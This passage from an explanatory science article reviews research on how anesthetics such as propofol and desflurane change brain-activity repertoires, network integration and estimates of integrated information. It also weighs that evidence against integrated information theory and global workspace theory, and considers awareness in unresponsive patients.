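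The fifth state did not fit this trend. It occurred mostly at 6 percent desflurane, yet the field potentials were small and fast, as in wakefulness. Many neurons were silent, while a few excitatory ones fired at about their waking rates. The rats' muscles were more active than during burst suppression but less than in wakefulness. This suggests partial arousal, but Lee and colleagues did not test whether the animals could respond.

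The 2016 result comes from comparing patterns dose by dose, so spontaneous shifts between states complicate it. If a recording at 6 percent contained several states, its pooled patterns would cover a wider range than the patterns in any one state. The repertoire could therefore have been small for minutes at a time yet looked normal over the whole recording.

### Recurring patterns in the human brain

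Human fMRI evidence generally supports a smaller repertoire of activity patterns under propofol. For the 2017 conference abstract *Differential Reduction of Repertoire of Functional Patterns in Sensory and Cognitive Neuronal Systems*, Liu, Lauer and colleagues, including Hudetz, scanned 15 volunteers during wakefulness, light sedation, deep sedation and recovery. In each of 116 brain regions, they calculated how much of the signal the five strongest patterns accounted for. A larger share means a narrower repertoire, because less of the signal is left for other patterns.

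The repertoire narrowed across the brain as sedation deepened. In six sensory areas, it narrowed further when the volunteers stopped responding to commands and widened again when they recovered. This is further evidence against treating sensory cortex as an exception. In four areas that handle higher cognition, the repertoire narrowed during light sedation and then stayed about the same, even after consciousness returned, so people can be conscious with a narrower repertoire in those areas.

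The order of patterns may matter as well as their number. In a 2020 study in *Science Advances*, Zirui Huang and colleagues at Michigan found that brain activity in conscious people follows a structured set of paths among recurring network patterns, which they called a "temporal circuit". Two of these networks, the dorsal attention network and the default mode network, tend to be active at opposite times. Scientific American associates the first with attention to the outside world and the second with consciousness of self. In conscious people, brain activity could move between them in either direction. Both networks were largely cut off from the circuit in people whom Michigan Medicine described as "unresponsive (and presumably unconscious)", whether from a drug or an injury.

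Some researchers argue that one method of cleaning noise from brain scans always makes networks appear to oppose each other. According to Scientific American, Huang's group avoided that method, so it cannot have created the opposition between these two networks. If Huang's account is right, the brain can keep a pattern but lose access to it. That would be compatible with the 2016 rat experiment, in which the classes remained but their proportions changed.

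*Graph models of brain state in deep anesthesia reveal sink state dynamics* (Wilsenach, Deane and colleagues, 2025) compared brain scans from 13 people during ten minutes of wakefulness and ten minutes of deep propofol anesthesia. It used a separate hidden Markov model for each condition. This kind of model treats the scans as a sequence of recurring states and estimates the probability of moving from one to another. The model for wakefulness had 32 states, and the model for anesthesia had 18.

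Under anesthesia, two "sink" states, to which the brain kept returning, together took up at least half of the time on average. No two waking states took up more than 20 percent. The group summarized the difference with the information rate, which for a sequence of this kind is

H = −Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

where πᵢ is the long-run share of time in state *i* and pᵢⱼ is the probability that state *j* comes next. The rate is zero if every state has only one possible successor and rises as the next state becomes harder to predict. It was 1.82 in wakefulness and 0.94 under anesthesia. A difference remained when Wilsenach and colleagues varied the number of states in the models, so the smaller number of states under anesthesia cannot fully explain it.

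The same scans also gave evidence of reduced integration. The group calculated global efficiency, a measure of how easily information could pass through a network, from the functional connectivity of each state and found that it was lower in the anesthesia states. Brain regions also stayed in small, fixed groups instead of regrouping from one state to the next. Both changes that Alkire, Hudetz and Tononi proposed appeared in the same people at the same dose, although the evidence of reduced integration is only correlational.

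The experiment does not show when the sink states become dominant, because the models compared only wakefulness with a propofol concentration well above the minimum that causes loss of consciousness. People with the same estimated concentration in the brain also spent different amounts of time in the strongest sink state, and this time increased with age. Wilsenach and colleagues suggested that visits to the less common states might reflect brief burst suppression, partial arousal or dreamlike experiences.

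## What human studies show about integration and consciousness

Human studies can test the link between integration and consciousness more directly than rat studies, because people can say afterward what they experienced under a drug. Since 2018, Hudetz has co-written several human studies with Huang, Mashour and others at Michigan. Most found less integration in people who had stopped responding, but the result depends on the measure, the brain areas and the signal frequency.

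### Connectivity during sedation and sleep

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Timescales of Intrinsic BOLD Signal Dynamics and Functional Connectivity*, asked whether propofol slows fMRI signals as well as weakening the connections between brain regions. They scanned 23 volunteers at different stages of propofol sedation and recovery. They measured autocorrelation, a signal's correlation with itself slightly earlier, which is high when the signal changes slowly. During sedation, autocorrelation rose and the signals in neighboring voxels became more alike. These local changes appeared before average connectivity among 226 areas across the brain fell. They concluded that propofol synchronizes nearby neurons, which may then impede communication over longer distances.

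This sequence can't explain every kind of unconsciousness. In 12 patients under deep propofol anesthesia and 21 patients with disorders of consciousness, autocorrelation and local similarity fell instead of rising. Long-range connectivity fell in all three groups.

In 2024 Hyunwoo Jang, Huang, Hudetz and Mashour introduced the integration-segregation difference, which is the whole network's global efficiency minus its clustering coefficient. Efficiency is high when few steps separate any two regions, and clustering is high when a region's neighbors also connect to each other. If six regions form two separate triangles, clustering is 1, but only 6 of the 15 pairs have any path between them, so efficiency is 0.4 and the difference is −0.6. If the only connections instead run from one hub to the other five regions, clustering is 0, efficiency is about 0.67 and the difference is about +0.67.

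The difference was about zero in awake people and shifted toward segregation during sleep and anesthesia, according to Kelly Malcom's article for Michigan, *The brain in balance*. But zero cannot be a sign of consciousness by itself. A network with no connections also scores zero, and so does one in which every region connects to every other, because its efficiency and clustering are both 1.

*Opposing Network Patterns of Integration–Segregation in Psychedelic and Sedated States of Consciousness*, a 2026 preprint by Dai, Jang and colleagues, including Hudetz, compares sedation and sleep with psychedelic states. The researchers combined eight sets of fMRI scans and compared each state with wakefulness in the same experiment. Besides connectivity and efficiency, they calculated "interaction complexity", which measures how evenly the interactions between regions are spread over independent patterns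 within windows of five images. It is 0 if one pattern accounts for all the interactions and 1 if all patterns contribute equally.

| State | People | Connectivity between networks | Connectivity within networks | Efficiency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSD | 15 | Higher | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Psilocybin | 7 | Higher | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Ketamine, low dose | 12 | Higher | Lower | Higher | Higher |
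| Nitrous oxide, low dose | 15 | Higher | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Non-REM sleep, stages N1 and N2 | 33 and 29 | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Propofol, 1.9 µg/ml | 12 or 14 | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Propofol, 2.4 µg/ml | 26 | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Propofol, 2.7 µg/ml | 27 | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |

The preprint gives both 12 and 14 as the number of people at the lowest propofol dose. Its sample also overlaps with that of the 2018 study, since both describe 15 volunteers at the Medical College of Wisconsin with identical average drug concentrations. The two results are therefore not fully independent.

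The results only partly fit Dai and colleagues' description of the pattern as a "mirror image". Connectivity within networks fell in every state, whereas a simple shift from integration to segregation should have raised it during sleep and sedation. The better-supported finding is that connectivity between networks, efficiency and complexity all fell when people were sedated or asleep. Both changes proposed in the 2008 review appeared together, as they did in Wilsenach and colleagues' scans.

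The results show that the content of experience can change greatly while these measures move in the opposite direction from sedation. They don't show that people on LSD are more conscious than people who have taken nothing. The group warned that more integration does not always mean a greater capacity for consciousness, and gave seizures as an example.

### Coupling that increases under propofol

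Anesthesia usually weakens connectivity between the front and back of the brain. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Windows to Consciousness*, pooled six studies with 97 participants and found a significant reduction, although the effect size varied considerably between studies. They also described an exception from Ma and colleagues, who analyzed recordings from electrodes on monkeys' cortex and found that propofol increased coupling between the frontal eye field and the lateral intraparietal area. These areas, one frontal and one parietal, help control eye movements, and dense fibers connect them directly.

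Coupling also increased between other densely connected areas. Ma and colleagues suggested that earlier studies had missed this because they chose sites by physical distance, without checking whether fibers connected them. If so, anesthesia might strengthen some direct connections while weakening the average connection across the brain.

Mashour replied that stronger coupling between two areas does not necessarily mean that more information passes between them. Hudetz had made a similar point about rising connectivity in general. The monkey result could still be consistent with a loss of integration, but only if information transfer in that circuit fell, and a rise in coupling cannot establish that it did.

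A researcher could also report more or less coupling in the same patient, depending on the frequency of the signals measured. At doses of propofol that keep patients unconscious for surgery, slow waves appear across the scalp but lose their coordination between cortical regions, according to *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation*. Meanwhile, rhythms of 8 to 12 cycles per second become coherent over the front of the head.

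### Core and matrix cells in the thalamus

Long-range connectivity between cortical areas may fail because the thalamus no longer supports it. The thalamus contains at least two kinds of relay cell. Core cells send signals to well-defined areas of cortex, such as those for vision or touch. Matrix cells connect more diffusely with the upper layers of the cortex, including areas that combine information from several senses.

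In 2024 Huang, Mashour and Hudetz scanned healthy volunteers before, during and after propofol sedation. Malcom reported in *How the brain's inner chamber governs your state of consciousness* that deep sedation sharply reduced the thalamic activity linked to higher cortex, leaving a pattern dominated by individual senses. The scans could not separate the two kinds of thalamic cell, so the group used gene activity to identify where each was common. The change was more closely associated with matrix cells. Hudetz told Malcom that these cells' widespread connections with higher cortex are "critical for consciousness", but a match between maps of thalamic activity and gene activity cannot establish that.

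In *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) found a similar association in people under sevoflurane. They did not find it in mice, perhaps because the mice were under lighter anesthesia or because the rodent thalamus has a different makeup.

Within the cortex, Luppi and colleagues found the largest losses of integrated information mainly in visual, movement and touch areas. Earlier fMRI studies had reported that primary sensory networks were relatively well preserved. Luppi and colleagues attributed the difference to the earlier studies' use of ordinary correlation, but Dai and colleagues also used ordinary correlation and found the strongest reductions in these lower-level areas. The areas that lost the most integrated information had more activity in *PVALB*, a gene that marks one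 class of inhibitory neuron, so the drugs may act most strongly where these neurons are common.

### Estimating Φ from an EEG

According to IIT, integrated information should fall when consciousness does. Kim, Hudetz and colleagues tested this prediction in 19 volunteers (*Estimating the Integrated Information Measure Phi from High-Density Electroencephalography*, 2018). Ten received a small dose of ketamine and later a larger one that stopped them from responding to commands. The other nine received propofol followed by isoflurane, which produced burst suppression in five.

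An exact calculation was impossible, because 128 electrodes can be split into two groups in about 1.7 × 10³⁸ ways. Kim and colleagues discarded 32 channels and drew 600 random sets of eight from the remaining 96. Eight channels can be split in only 127 ways, so a computer could find the weakest split in each set. The researchers then averaged the results. This average cannot detect integration that appears only in larger sets.

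For each split, they used a formula from Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*. In bits, it is

φ = ½ log₂ [det Σ(E₁) · det Σ(E₂) / det Σ(E)]

where E₁ and E₂ are the errors left when a linear model predicts each half from its own signals at another moment, and E is the error when it predicts both halves together. The determinant, det Σ, measures the overall spread of the errors. Suppose each half is a single channel with an error variance of 0.8. If using both channels lowers each variance to 0.6 and the errors are unrelated, φ is ½ log₂ (0.64 / 0.36), or about 0.42 bits. If combining them does not improve the prediction and the errors are unrelated, φ is zero.

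A shared source can make φ positive without any interaction. Suppose the two error variances stay at 0.8, but the errors have a correlation of 0.6 because both electrodes pick up the same activity. The joint determinant falls from 0.64 to about 0.41, and φ is about 0.32 bits even though neither channel helps predict the other. Kim and colleagues tried to limit this problem by sampling electrodes from across the head and subtracting the φ of shuffled recordings. But shuffling also breaks up shared signals, so the subtraction may not remove their effect.

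Φ, the causal quantity that IIT defines, depends on how a system would behave from every possible state. In principle, an experimenter would put the system into each state and observe what follows. A recording contains only the states that occurred, so even a perfect statistical estimate would not be the same quantity. Suppose one region would silence another whenever the first became highly active, but the first stayed quiet throughout the recording. That influence would count toward the theoretical Φ but would not affect the estimate.

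The results only partly fit IIT's prediction. In both experiments, estimated Φ fell in the alpha band (8 to 13 cycles per second) when people stopped responding but rose in the delta, theta and gamma bands. Kim and colleagues focused on alpha because it had the most long-range connections. Φ in that band tended to be lower when the network was split into more modules (a correlation of −0.87). IIT does not single out alpha, so the drop in alpha is weak support for the theory. The group acknowledged that the increases in the other bands did not match its expectations from the theory.

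During the silent periods of burst suppression, Φ was close to zero in every band, as expected. During bursts, it was as high as in wakefulness or higher, although the reasoning of the 2008 review implies that Φ should be low during such stereotyped activity. Kim and colleagues considered whether consciousness might briefly return during a burst, but noted that the contribution to Φ had moved from the back of the head to the front. Another possibility is that their estimate failed to detect the loss of variety.

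Other estimates differ on whether Φ falls at all. Luppi and colleagues compared two formulas for Φ in fMRI recordings from people, macaques, marmosets and mice. The older formula subtracts the information in each part from the information in the whole. If two regions hold identical copies of one persistent bit, the whole carries 1 bit about its future and each part carries the same bit, which gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The newer formula adds back the bit that the older one subtracted twice, so the result is zero.

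With the newer formula, integrated information fell under anesthesia in all four species, although for one drug combination in mice the fall was significant only when the group analyzed sets of six regions instead of pairs. With the older formula, it did not change in people or macaques and rose in mice and marmosets. The older formula can also give negative values, which make little sense for integration, and that is a good reason to prefer the newer one. But these results support the newer statistic more than they support IIT, because the theory's own Φ has not been measured.

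### Integrated information theory or a global workspace?

Global workspace theory would also predict a loss of integration, because information cannot reach many brain systems if they stop communicating. Mashour has supported this theory in his writing, including a 2020 review with two of its leading proponents, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Stanislas Dehaene. Hudetz and his co-authors did not choose between the theories in either the Kim paper or the Dai paper. Kim and colleagues tested a prediction of IIT and reported mixed results, while Dai and colleagues avoided relying on any single theory.

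Both theories can accommodate the results from one set of monkey recordings, which shows how hard the theories are to separate. *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness* reports that stimulating the central thalamus of anesthetized macaques returned correlations among the areas of the proposed workspace almost to their waking pattern. Luppi and colleagues analyzed the same experiment and found that integrated information recovered too.

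Location could provide a better test. Ding and colleagues explain that workspace theory gives frontal and parietal areas a central role, whereas IIT places consciousness mainly in a posterior "hot zone" of parietal, temporal and occipital cortex. Kim and colleagues found that posterior electrodes contributed most to alpha-band Φ during waking, and that this pattern faded under anesthesia. The result appears to favor IIT, but it could also arise because alpha rhythms are normally strongest at the back of the head in relaxed people.

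*An implementation of integrated information theory in resting-state fMRI* reports a result that fits the workspace theory at least as well. The researchers applied a later version of Φ to scans of 17 people under propofol. Changes in Φ closely followed the level of consciousness in the frontoparietal and dorsal attention networks but varied elsewhere. A decisive experiment would need to disrupt one proposed location, spare the other, and establish whether the person still had experiences.

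### Experience without a response

Most of these studies used responses to commands to decide who was conscious, but a conscious person may fail to respond because of paralysis, because the request did not register, or because the drug removed the will to act. The isolated forearm technique can detect awareness in patients who are paralyzed for surgery. Before giving the paralyzing drug, the anesthesiologist inflates a cuff around one arm to keep the drug out of the hand, then asks the patient to squeeze. Some patients who appear unconscious do so, often without remembering it later. Squeezing on command is good evidence of awareness, but a patient who does not squeeze may still be dreaming.

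Researchers can use brain scans to look for a deliberate response that requires no movement. Dai and colleagues describe a Michigan protocol in which volunteers squeezed a rubber ball on request and, between trials, imagined playing tennis or moving through a space. In 2018 Huang, Hudetz and colleagues reported that one volunteer's scans still showed signs of deliberate mental imagery after propofol had stopped the person from responding. This single case shows that a person can be conscious while unresponsive under propofol, though not how common such covert consciousness is.

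Dreams appear to be much more common. In *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025) sedated 20 volunteers with propofol until only a loud call and a firm squeeze of the shoulder muscle could rouse them. They woke each volunteer up to three times and asked what they had been experiencing. Of 52 attempts, 24 produced reports of experience, five produced reports of no experience, and 23 gave no usable answer. Volunteers therefore reported experience in 83 percent of the usable answers. Counting every unusable answer as no experience would lower the figure to 46 percent.

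The group also tested whether the complexity of brain activity differed between these reports. One measure was based on the EEG response to a TMS pulse. The other was Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is high when a signal contains many different sequences and is hard to compress.

| Measure | Awake, eyes closed | Sedated, all recordings | Sedated, experience reported | Sedated, no experience reported |
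|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to TMS | 53.6 | 22.1 | 21.7 | 27.3 |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 0.309 | 0.274 | 0.278 | 0.270 |

Both measures clearly distinguished wakefulness from sedation, but neither distinguished reports of experience from reports of none. With only five reports of no experience, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The TMS recordings also ended a minute before each awakening, so they may not have coincided with the dream. The volunteers could have invented some reports while waking up confused, although they rarely made up answers to trick questions. Still, Bajwa and colleagues had good reason to argue that researchers should not call a state unconscious just because its complexity is low.

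The median propofol concentration in the awakening study was 2.0 micrograms per milliliter, within the range of 1.9 to 2.7 in the scans that Dai and colleagues used. Some of the people whose brains showed reduced integration may therefore have been dreaming. Scans from REM sleep, when vivid dreams are common and people do not respond, would have been a useful comparison, but Dai and colleagues had none.

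These measures also do not always track experience under drugs or brain stimulation. In Luppi and colleagues' macaques, integrated information fell under ketamine, which can leave people with experiences they cannot report at the time. Across the monkeys that received thalamic stimulation, four measures together explained 57 percent of the variation in a behavioral arousal score, and integrated information accounted for about half of that. Because the score recorded behavior, this result links the measures to responsiveness. Weak stimulation of another part of the thalamus slightly raised integrated information without waking the animals.

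The brain can also process information without any evidence of experience. In 2026 researchers reported that the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, processed language in people under anesthesia. Neurons that distinguish words show that speech still reaches and affects the brain, but not that the person hears or understands it. Measures of integration have the same problem because, as Kim and colleagues noted, some integration may occur without awareness.
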